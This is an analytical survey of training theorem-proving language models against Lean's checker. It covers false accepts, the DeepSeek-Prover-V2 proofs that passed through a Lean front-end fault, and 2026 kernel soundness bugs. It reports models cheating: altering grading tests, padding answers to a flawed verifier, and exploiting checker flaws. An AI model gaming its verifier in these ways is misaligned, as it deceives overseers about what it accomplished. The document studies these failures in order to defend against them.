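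Skill at informal proofs doesn't automatically carry over to Lean either. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given 128 attempts at each of 60 olympiad-style problems, proved 20.0 per cent of the easier ones in Lean and 3.3 per cent of the harder ones. Giving it a correct informal proof did not increase the number it could solve. Evidence is mixed on whether models should write their own informal proof first. In *FormalMATH* (2025), adding an informal solution to the prompt was no better than letting the model reason freely. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), writing an informal proof first raised the number of accepted proofs from 10 to 20 out of 63. Both experiments changed the prompt, not the training.

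Lean's verdicts can help informal reasoning indirectly, as training labels for a model that judges it. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs in ordinary language, then trained models to predict the labels. These judges beat those trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels, since the human labels were for a different set of solutions.

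None of these studies measures how a Lean reward alone affects a model's informal mathematics. That would require giving two copies of a model the same supervised training, then training only one of them further with Lean's feedback as the reward.

Evidence on code is similarly indirect. Mistral AI used Leanstral, which it had trained mainly for mathematics, to look for bugs in 57 Rust repositories. A separate program translated the code into Lean, and Leanstral guessed which properties the code should have and tried to prove or disprove them. It flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported. This shows that Leanstral can prove facts about programs, but not that its training made it better at writing ordinary code. Its training had also included work with files and command-line tools, so the results may not come from mathematical training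 alone.

### What acceptance leaves out

A pass-or-fail reward gives the same credit to any two proofs of a theorem that Lean accepts. One proof might have ten lines and introduce a lemma that would help with many other theorems, while the other has 80 lines of repetitive calculation.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 2019 olympiad question that Kim and Yun's model failed to solve. In three sampled attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 substituted many values into the equation for the unknown function f or guessed the final form, then left the rest to automatic tactics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked only to propose intermediate results, derived f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), an identity that shows f must be linear and that a reader can learn from and use elsewhere.

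Length is easy to measure, and AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic already favours short proofs. But a short proof isn't always readable, because a single call to a powerful tactic may hide the whole argument. *ImProver 2* (2026), which describes small models that rewrite Lean proofs, therefore also measures how well a proof divides into parts and how it depends on the surrounding library. Uneven style makes a library harder to maintain and affects later provers that train on it.

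A reward for proving one theorem gives no credit for a lemma that helps to prove the next, though such lemmas can be valuable. In an experiment for *ProofEvolve* (2026), a system solved 19.8 per cent of its targets when it kept a growing library of earlier results, and 7.3 per cent when the library was emptied before each target. Provers may also fail to use lemmas they are given. Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 often did not use the proved lemmas in its prompt and started from scratch, so they gave the final step to general-purpose models.

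Provers are also usually rewarded for working from definitions they are given, but in applied mathematics, choosing the definitions is often part of the task. *Construction-Verification* (2026) reports that specialised provers frequently did not follow instructions to define data structures and instead tried to fit the whole problem into one theorem.

### Adding human examples to the reward

Qualities such as readability are hard to write down as a formula, but human work provides examples of them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier's verdict with a second model, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish human solutions from the trained model's. The reward is

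r = V × D

where V is the usual pass-or-fail verdict and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. An ideal discriminator would set D = h / (h + m), where h is how often human solutions have the features in question and m is how often the model's do. In a story-writing experiment, about 10 per cent of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of those from a model trained on a judge's verdicts alone. If tone were the only feature, an ominous story from that model would get a D of about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so the model can't rely on one trick for long.

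In a test of Python bug fixing, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, and the model's edits were close in size to those of human programmers. Training on the verdict alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

Another test used arithmetic puzzles with a deliberately flawed verifier, which let the model alter the tests that would grade its answer. When the verifier's verdict was the only reward, the model learned to cheat in over 96 per cent of its outputs, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the combined reward, it cheated in about 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. The examples came from another language model, and a tenth of them contained cheating. Cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise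 it. Multiplying the two terms mattered because adding them would let a cheating output keep its reward from the verifier.

Damani and colleagues did not test formal proofs. The human examples could come from mathlib, but someone would have to decide which features of a proof to give the discriminator. When the discriminator received whole stories instead of summaries, it relied mostly on their length, and training became unstable.

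The method could also discourage unusual proofs. Suppose Lean accepts two of four attempts, and the discriminator gives one a D of 0.6 and the other 0.1. The rewards are 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are 1.71, −0.30, −0.70 and −0.70. Training would make the second accepted proof less likely, although it is correct. A prover that needs to find rare proofs might therefore do better with a weaker preference for human style, such as one that cuts an accepted proof's reward by at most a few per cent.

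## Have models been rewarded for proofs that prove nothing?

Damani and colleagues used a puzzle verifier with a deliberate flaw, which their model learned to exploit almost every time. A pipeline built around Lean makes mistakes far less often. But training reinforces only the attempts that the checker accepts, so the harm depends on what share of those attempts are false accepts, meaning outputs that earn the reward without proving the given statement.

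Suppose a model finds a true proof of a hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts and a false accept once in 1,000. With eight attempts at each of 10,000 such theorems, it would earn about 88 rewards, 80 for false accepts and 8 for true proofs. Ten of every eleven rewarded attempts would be false, although the checker was wrong about only 0.1 per cent of all attempts. If the rate of false accepts stays at one in 1,000, the share depends on how often the model also finds a true proof:

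| True proofs per attempt | Rewarded attempts that are false (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 91 |
| 0 (a false statement) | 100 |

A flaw that hardly matters on easy theorems can therefore account for most of the reward on hard ones. Machine-translated training sets also contain statements like the one in the last row. Filters that drop groups of attempts with no successes don't help, because a wrongly accepted proof counts as a success and its group is kept.

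Training then makes the imbalance worse. In expert iteration, a model that fitted its accepted proofs perfectly would write a false one ten times out of eleven. A policy gradient also increases the ratio of false accepts to true proofs. Suppose a model has three possible outputs (a true proof, a false accept and a failure), each with its own parameter and a probability proportional to e raised to that parameter. The expected gradient for an output is its probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. The false accept starts out ten times as common as the true proof, so its parameter rises ten times as fast. By the time half of all attempts are false accepts, they outnumber true proofs by about 270 to 1.

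### The fault behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2's "skill"

In the April 2025 version of their paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues reported that their 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts when it wrote proofs directly, but only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning helped it on the other benchmarks. The small model also solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had missed, which brought the total solved from 49 by the large model alone to 62 by the two together. They noticed that the small model often used library functions for the sizes of finite sets, which the large model did not, and presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning.

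Two of these proofs appeared in the paper's appendix. The day after the release, a reader pointed out in the Lean community's discussion of the model that both relied on `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. This tactic searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. If it finds none, it prints suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`. Other members reran the two proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found them incomplete. Someone also rechecked all the released miniF2F proofs and at first reported no problems, because the recheck relied on a warning that Lean had failed to print. A text search then confirmed that one released proof, of a validation problem, used `apply?`.

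The fault was in Lean's front end. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) reproduced it in a few lines. When a proof combined `apply?` with a certain kind of type error, Lean 4.9.0 reported neither the error nor the placeholder. It also dropped the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. DeepSeek's pipeline found no error message and counted the proof as correct. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault, but it is unclear whether anyone had known about it before.

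Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that DeepSeek could have used:

| Check | Would it have caught the fault? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file with Lean's standard tool | No | Lean reports no error |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | Yes | Lean complains that the theorem does not exist |
| Rechecking the exported proofs with the kernel | No | The dropped theorem is not among them |
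| Comparing the result with the original statement | Yes | The expected theorem is missing |

Some forum members argued that DeepSeek had made the serious mistake, because its pipeline never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the theorem. Rute replied that most users rely on Lean's ordinary messages, so a fault in them matters even if the kernel is sound.

Rute counted at least three invalid proofs, one for miniF2F and two in the appendix. The miniF2F test score of 88.9 per cent did not depend on any of them. Without the invalid miniF2F proof, the validation score falls from 91.0 to 90.6 per cent. On PutnamBench, all 13 extra solutions are in doubt. If all 13 are invalid, the small model's total falls from 23 to 10, and its puzzling advantage when run without reasoning disappears. The large model's 49 solutions did not show the suspicious pattern.

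Rute asked DeepSeek to recheck every reported proof and correct the scores, and the company sent its PutnamBench solutions to the benchmark's maintainer for verification. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) cites DeepSeek's report for both the fault and the small model's exploitation of it, so Ren and colleagues have evidently revised the account they gave in April.

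### Did training teach the pattern?

Ren and colleagues trained the small model on accepted proofs from expert iteration and on attempts from the large model's reinforcement learning, then gave it reinforcement learning of its own. If the checker had the same fault throughout, the small model could have learned the pattern from invalid proofs at any of these stages.

The pattern's rarity is evidence against a strong effect. One forum participant noted that you would expect a model with a guaranteed way to win to use it everywhere, yet only one released miniF2F proof uses it. This may be because the trick works only when the proof also contains the right kind of type error, so the model would rarely have encountered it in training.

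In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) thinks the fault probably affected both the reported results and the training. He also argues that published models are more likely to contain subtle exploits that their developers missed, because a model that found an easy way to switch off checking would soon produce nothing else, and its developers would not release it. DeepSeek could find out what happened by counting the invalid proofs among those accepted at each stage of training.

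### Compiled evaluation in Kimina-Prover

Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F proofs have a milder problem. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, ran a stricter checker, SafeVerify, on them. All passed except 11 that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by calculation.

Lean can check a claim such as "there are 11 primes up to 31" in two ways. The kernel can do the calculation itself by its fixed rules, which may be slow. Or `native_decide` can compile the calculation into machine code, run it and adopt the answer as an axiom. Anyone who accepts a `native_decide` proof must also trust the compiler and the hand-written code that replaces some of Lean's definitions when a program runs. A participant in Rute's discussion said there are hundreds of these replacements and noted that Lean does not track them as it tracks axioms.

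Nobody has shown that any of the 11 proofs is invalid. GasStationManager examined one with the help of OpenAI's o3 model and found that the proof used the tactic to count the members of a small set. If all 11 are among the 197 test problems that the large Kimina model solved, counting them as unsolved would lower its score from 80.7 to 76.2 per cent.

*ProofGate* audited 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover and reports separate results with and without trust in the compiler. With the compiler trusted, every proof passed and none contained the placeholder. The audit covers 438 DeepSeek proofs for miniF2F, one fewer than the 439 solved problems Ren and colleagues had reported. The missing proof may be the invalid validation proof.

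A pipeline that allows only Lean's three standard axioms, as AlphaProof's did, would give these 11 proofs no reward. GasStationManager thinks it is reasonable to allow compiled evaluation if the developers decide on it before training and understand the risk. Rewarding proofs that use it encourages a prover to turn problems into calculations, and any compiler bug could then cause the checker to accept invalid proofs.

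### An audit of proofs found by search

Vamshi and Yang provide the most systematic count of false accepts so far. Their search system leaves the prover's weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. One copy of the model proposes four possible next steps for a proof plan, in ordinary language.
2. A second copy rates each step from 0 to 1.
3. A third copy writes several complete Lean proofs that follow the plan.
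4. The system adds the rating to the share of those proofs that Lean accepts, and uses the total to choose which plan to extend next.

They compared this with plain sampling from the same models. For every accepted proof, they then had Lean list the theorem's axioms and rejected the proof if the list included the one that stands for a placeholder. The audit removed proofs only from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model, and only on PutnamBench. The numbers of problems solved there, out of 659, were:

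| Method and attempts per problem | DeepSeek, before the audit | DeepSeek, after the audit | Goedel-Prover-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| Sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 | 22 |
| Search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 36 |

With search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve eight more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2, but after the audit it trailed by 11. Search still looks useful, since it solved more problems than sampling both before and after the audit.

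Search produced more false accepts than sampling, but also more valid proofs. With 128 attempts, false accepts made up 43 per cent of the problems apparently solved by search and 44 per cent of those apparently solved by sampling. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that search caused the larger number. The search score probably isn't the cause, because a false accept can affect the score only after it has occurred, and the table counts each problem once. The plans may be a better explanation, because they call for explicit intermediate steps, and the prover can leave a gap at each one.

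The same audit found no false accepts from Goedel-Prover-V2 or a small Kimina model. This suggests that the pattern is specific to DeepSeek's model, which is consistent with the model having learned it in training. But the audit did not train any of the models, so it cannot show how the pattern arose.

Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0 and conclude that the fault from version 4.9.0 was still present. Their example casts some doubt on this, because Lean had recorded the theorem and listed the placeholder among its axioms, whereas in the 2025 case Lean dropped the theorem and a request for its axioms would have failed. The checking server may have missed the placeholder for another reason. Either way, listing the axioms exposed the invalid proofs, while the server's ordinary check for placeholders did not.

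### What a flawed verifier does to training

These cases don't show what the same models would have learned from correct verdicts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) makes that comparison in a setting where the true reward for every answer can be calculated.

The experiment used access policies, rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's authorisation level. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision. A language model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal sufficient set that the model cites), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

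One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. If three features determine it and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the true reward is about 0.55. The flawed verifier gives full marks because the eight cited features are still enough to determine the decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each verifier, starting every run from the same point. On policies that the model had not seen in training, its true reward was 0.731 at the start. The results after training, with two figures where they ran the experiment twice, were:

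| Verifier used in training | Main error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | Overrates padded answers | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | Overrates padded answers | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Usually underrates answers | 0.678 and 0.648 |
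| Language model as judge | Slightly underrates answers | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's score, which served as the training reward, reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features.

Random misreading did about as much total damage, but the noisy verifier's reward ended well below the true reward, so nobody would have mistaken the result for progress. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that overrating does 2.3 times as much harm as underrating for the same amount of misranking. The estimate covers only training steps where the reward varied between answers and comes from a single set of runs.

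A proof checker underrates a correct proof when it times out on it, and overrates a bad one when it accepts it. The experiment suggests that these false accepts are harder to notice because they make the results look better, but it is much weaker evidence of how much damage they would do. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software and settings, the true reward was lower than with exact training in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations for why the gap was smaller but did not find the cause.

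The setting is also far from theorem proving, since the models were all small and their task was to explain access decisions. The sufficiency verifier rewarded padding every time, and a model could pad an answer by naming more features. A model can exploit a fault in Lean's front end only if it happens to write an unusual combination of commands. Arunkumar and colleagues treat verifiers for mathematics and code as exact, but pipelines like the one DeepSeek used are not.

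### Traps, negations and second checks

One proposed safeguard is to mix statements known to be false into the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, something in the pipeline is broken. At a rate of one false accept per 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts to prove such statements would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the flaw.

Rute doubts that the rate would be as high on traps. A language model may not seriously attempt a statement that is obviously false, so the traps have to look plausible. If false accepts occurred only once in 100,000 attempts at traps, reaching the same level of confidence would take 300,000 attempts. GasStationManager, who proposed the traps, worries that if developers discard every model that a trap catches, they may select models that cheat only on other statements.

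Traps can also miss an invalid proof of a true theorem, as in DeepSeek's miniF2F proof. The theorem is that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The proof misstated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means by writing the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, which Lean rounds down to 0 when m is 2 or more. The resulting intermediate claim, that the average of any two or more non-negative numbers is at least 1, is false, so `apply?` could not have proved it. But nobody would have chosen the theorem as a trap, because it is true.

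A second proposal is to have the model try to prove both a statement and its negation. In a consistent system, at most one of them can have a proof, so if the checker accepts both, the pipeline is flawed. This test doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which is true. A system like AlphaProof already tries to disprove the statements it trains on.

The test is weak on hard theorems because the checker must accept proofs of both the theorem and its negation, and if the model can't prove either, both must be false accepts. With eight attempts at each and a false-accept rate of one in 1,000, the chance of that is about 1 in 16,000. The test works better for a theorem the model can already prove, because one false accept on the negation is enough, and the chance of that is about 0.8 per cent. The negation then serves as an ordinary trap, and Rute's objection applies to it as well.

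The negation must also cover the whole statement. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean can correctly prove both "the assumptions imply C" and "the assumptions imply not C". A system that negates only the conclusion would then wrongly flag the checker as faulty, when the fault is in the problem's assumptions.

Rute favours using a fast check during training and a stricter one afterwards. In the strictest check, a separate program runs everything through the kernel again, including the library that the proof depends on. Another participant objected that this is too slow for a training loop. Rute's compromise treats the library as already checked and replays only the new proof, with a full replay every night or every week. This is safe only if the model cannot alter the library. The strict check must also confirm that the expected theorem is present, has the right statement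 and uses only permitted axioms. A tool called Comparator now performs this kind of comparison.

Members of the forum found that Lean 4.19's command for listing a theorem's axioms could report that there were none when an earlier error had kept the theorem from reaching the kernel. Lean's developers corrected the command, and a replay through the kernel would have exposed the missing theorem in any case.

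A strict check after training can correct the published scores, but by then the model has already learned from the false proofs that were accepted. GasStationManager therefore recommends using the safest possible check during training, arguing that this adds less cost than repairing a model after an expensive run. Developers could also recheck a random sample of accepted proofs while training continues. If 1 per cent of accepted proofs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false proof. The first accepted proofs of theorems that the model has long failed to solve deserve the most attention, because false proofs are likely to be most concentrated there. If half of those were false, a sample of five would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one.

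GasStationManager also tested whether language models could review proofs without running Lean. o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both identified the `apply?` line as a gap in DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof. But they also rejected a valid proof whose long chain of tactics they could not follow, and o3 reported type errors that didn't exist. If such a reviewer were part of the reward, it would penalise correct proofs that are hard to read. It would be more useful for choosing which accepted proofs to send for a stricter check.

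## How sound are the checkers themselves when models search for flaws?

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's invalid proofs were accepted because of a fault in Lean's front end, and they never reached the kernel. In 2026, people working with language models found faults in the kernel. These are harder to guard against, because rechecking a proof with the same faulty kernel repeats the mistake.

### Five layers that can fail

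Lean's verdict depends on its logic, its kernel, its front end, any code that the user's file runs during checking, and the machine.

The logic is the set of rules that the kernel applies. If these rules allow a proof of False, a proposition that should have no proof, then every other statement can be proved too, and a model that could prove False would earn the reward on every problem. In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved that the rules of an earlier version of Lean are consistent, assuming that set theory extended with certain very large infinite sets is consistent. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, this proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, partly because of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type whose values are built by fixed rules. It is nested if its definition uses the type inside another type, as when a tree consists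 of a label and a list of smaller trees.

A kernel can accept a false proof even if the logic is sound, because its programmers may have left out a check. The front end can give the kernel a different statement from the one in the file, or lose the theorem, as it did with DeepSeek's proofs.

Lean also lets a file define its own notation and tactics, and runs this code while it processes the file. Mathematicians find this metaprogramming useful, but the code can change how Lean reads later lines, write to the disk or tamper with Lean's record of proved theorems. Finally, Lean relies on a compiler, an operating system and hardware.

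Lean users have several tools for checking a proof they don't trust:

| Tool | What it does | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Reads Lean's compiled files and runs their contents through the official kernel again | Catches theorems that entered Lean's record without a kernel check | A kernel flaw or a changed statement |
| SafeVerify | Does the same, and compares the theorem and its axioms with a trusted reference file | Also catches changed statements and extra axioms | A kernel flaw, or a compiled file designed to mislead the tool |
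| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, exports it as plain data, then compares and checks the export | Also keeps the submitted code away from the checking process | A flaw in the kernel it uses or in the isolation |
| nanoda and other independent kernels | Check the exported proof with a separately written program | Catch bugs that only the official kernel has | A flaw that the kernels share, or a changed statement |

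Comparator's main advantage over the tools that read compiled files is its plain-data export, which lists definitions, statements and proof terms and contains no executable code. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file, and Comparator checks that the exported theorem matches that statement. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends that this file import only mathlib, so that both sides have a clear target.

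None of these tools can tell whether the trusted statement means what its author intended.

### The flaws of 2026

In March 2026, researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for kernel flaws. They found seven proofs of False in Rocq, but none in Lean's official kernel. One unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a kernel has no flaws, and by July people had found two in Lean's.

Patrick Hulin found one of these flaws with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem. Such a program already had simpler ways to do this, and the flaw didn't affect Comparator. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July.

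The other flaw was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Lean accepted Kumar's file, which contained no placeholders.

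Lean's developers later published a postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel replaces a nested inductive type with simpler auxiliary types before checking it. In some definitions, this step dropped one part, so the kernel never checked it. The front end does check that part, so the false proof had to use metaprogramming to bypass the front end. The developers describe the bug as a programming error, not a gap in Lean's logic, but it was in one of the features that *Lean4Lean* had identified two years earlier as complicating the theory.

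Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a repair an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. Lean's release notes confirm that the flaw got past even Comparator, because the export preserved the bad definition and passed it to the same faulty kernel.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the file exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was gone from the current version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its code for handling inductive types was ported from there.

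Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included more repairs. Its release notes list six actual or possible soundness bugs, including the two from July. Four didn't affect Comparator, but the other two, including the Collatz flaw, could let a false proof past it unless the user also ran an independent kernel such as nanoda.

The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw outside the kernel while testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. Its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that the compiled version of one string function could give a different result from its logical definition. The company combined ordinary evaluation with `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code, to derive a contradiction and then a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's list of axioms for the theorem included the extra one that `native_decide` adds, so a pipeline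 that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected it. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Were any of these flaws found in training?

Each of these cases shows that a person with a strong model can find or exploit a kernel flaw, but none shows a prover discovering one by trial and error and exploiting it to earn a training reward. The March researchers were looking for flaws on purpose, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. Hulin reported his discovery as a bug. Kumar used his false disproof to publicise a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker that has been formally proved correct.

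OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers. Outsiders don't know whether it found all of them by deliberately searching or whether models found some while trying to earn a reward. The company could settle this by saying what task the model had when each bug was found.

Both July flaws required metaprogramming, so a prover that can write only ordinary tactics under a fixed theorem could not have exploited them. Restricting what a model may write is therefore a useful defence during training, but it is harder to apply to a model that works on whole Lean projects, where custom tactics may be legitimate. A search for forbidden words can also miss code that changes how Lean interprets the text, so checking the exported proof is safer than relying on the search alone.

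### How much does a second kernel help?

Leonardo de Moura argues that Lean can be trusted because its kernels are small and independently implemented. Experts can study a small kernel closely, and a false proof can fool a careful user only by passing every kernel they run. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* likewise supports writing kernels in several programming languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

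Let a and b be the events that two kernels accept a given false proof. Then

P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b given a)

Suppose each of two kernels accepts one in 10,000 false proofs. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in 100 million. But if the second kernel copies part of the first and shares a tenth of its errors, both accept at least one in 100,000. The copied code in lean4lean caused a shared error of this kind with the Collatz flaw.

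Independence is also a poor assumption when someone builds a proof to defeat both kernels. Kumar's file combined two unrelated bugs, and a model exposed to the bug reports for each kernel could do the same. The calculation is more relevant to a model that finds flaws by chance.

A second kernel also helps in training if the model earns a reward only when both kernels accept a proof. A proof that fools just one kernel then scores 0, so training doesn't reinforce it as a step towards fooling both. The model would have to exploit a bug in each kernel in a single attempt before training could make the combination more common.

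Requiring two kernels to accept a proof increases the rate of false rejections. If each kernel independently times out on 2 per cent of correct proofs, about 4 per cent will be rejected. A trainer can reduce this by leaving an attempt out of the update when the second kernel times out, instead of scoring it as a failed proof.

Kumar's case supports part of de Moura's argument. The current nanoda rejected the false proof, and the developers fixed Lean within an hour of the report. But old copies of both kernels remained vulnerable, and a training run may use the same copy for weeks. Automatic grading is also vulnerable. Lean's public leaderboard for formalisation problems uses Comparator to verify solutions, so a flaw that survives the export could produce a false entry before anyone looks at the proof.

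### A wager on false proofs

In September 2026, two specialists disagreed about how long a false proof could survive expert attention and bet $256 on it. Max has worked on formal methods and cybersecurity, and Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports mathlib. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

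- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on the community's forum.
- It is false, because it exploits a flaw in Lean or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.
- Experts take at least 48 hours to discover this.

Max expects AI companies to train heavily on Lean because it supplies automatic rewards. He argues that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. His experience in security has also taught him to expect attacks from unexpected directions, such as Rowhammer, in which a program changes the contents of memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. Checking Lean's logic or source code would not reveal this kind of fault.

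Thomas agrees that Lean has more bugs and that models will exploit some of them, but he doubts that the result could deceive experts for long. An invalid proof that the kernel accepts still has to look normal under every other inspection, and Lean's metaprogramming lets experts invent new inspections quickly. For example, they can turn each exported definition back into source text and run it through the front end. The faulty definition in the Collatz file fails this test at once, because the front end makes the check that the kernel omitted. Experts can work on the plain-data export in a fresh copy of Lean, where the attacker's code can't interfere.

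Thomas also points out that the commands for altering Lean's behaviour are distinctive and usually easy to find. He is less confident about finding a small exploit hidden in an enormous body of code, and models can now write tens of millions of lines. He says he pays little attention in his analysis to errors in the trusted statement.

The Collatz case doesn't clearly favour either side. Three days passed between publication and the bug report, but people who examined the proof could tell that it was cheating, and the published dates don't show how quickly. Thomas has the stronger argument about a famous result, which many experts will inspect with every tool they have. A training run lacks that protection, because the checker may accept thousands of proofs an hour and nobody reads most of them. Thomas could therefore win the bet even if models learned to exploit a kernel flaw in training.

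### Checking 17 million lines

Two months later, the Lean community had to verify a proof far too large for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments in the code. Alpöge chose not to publish a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and he acknowledged that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

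Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions for such proofs eight days earlier, as Torres (2026) recounts in *No. 035*. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces:

| Buzzard's question | How the communities checked | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed mathlib's existing definition | Yes |
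| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it and obtained the same proof export | Yes |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only mathlib | Yes |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several kernels checked the exported proof | No flaw found |

Identical exports from many computers make a hardware fault or a compromised machine unlikely, but they can't rule out malicious code in the source, which would run in every build. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who kept a public log of the checks, therefore also reported a build cut off from the network and from the rest of the machine. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, that build's export matched the original byte for byte.

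The separate statement file guards against redefined terms. If Alpöge's code had changed the meaning of "zero" or "real part", its final theorem could have looked like the Riemann hypothesis but been an easier claim. The two comparison tools, Comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, confirmed that the theorem's statement exactly matched mathlib's. The five main theorems, four of which cover a generalised form of the hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

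Running several kernels was especially important because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips the front end's usual checks and relies on the kernel alone. Kumar's false disproof had also bypassed the front end. nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the Riemann proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, lean4lean reached its computation limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

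con-leche and con-ron each have a formal proof of their own soundness, which takes set theory as its starting point. This covers both the logic and the kernel, the layers in which the most damaging flaws could lie. Such a guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the computer runs the checker correctly.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the kernel had not finished its run on the full export, and neither had the kernel stages of Comparator. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, also describes the full-export run as unfinished. By then, Lean's own checker had replayed and accepted every module separately. That replay reads the compiled files and takes each module's imports as given, whereas a run on the full export starts from plain data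 and checks everything together. The statement may refer to the replay or to another volunteer's run.

This gap matters less because four other kernels had accepted the full proof. Sutherland put the chance of anything being wrong at "approximately zero". The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

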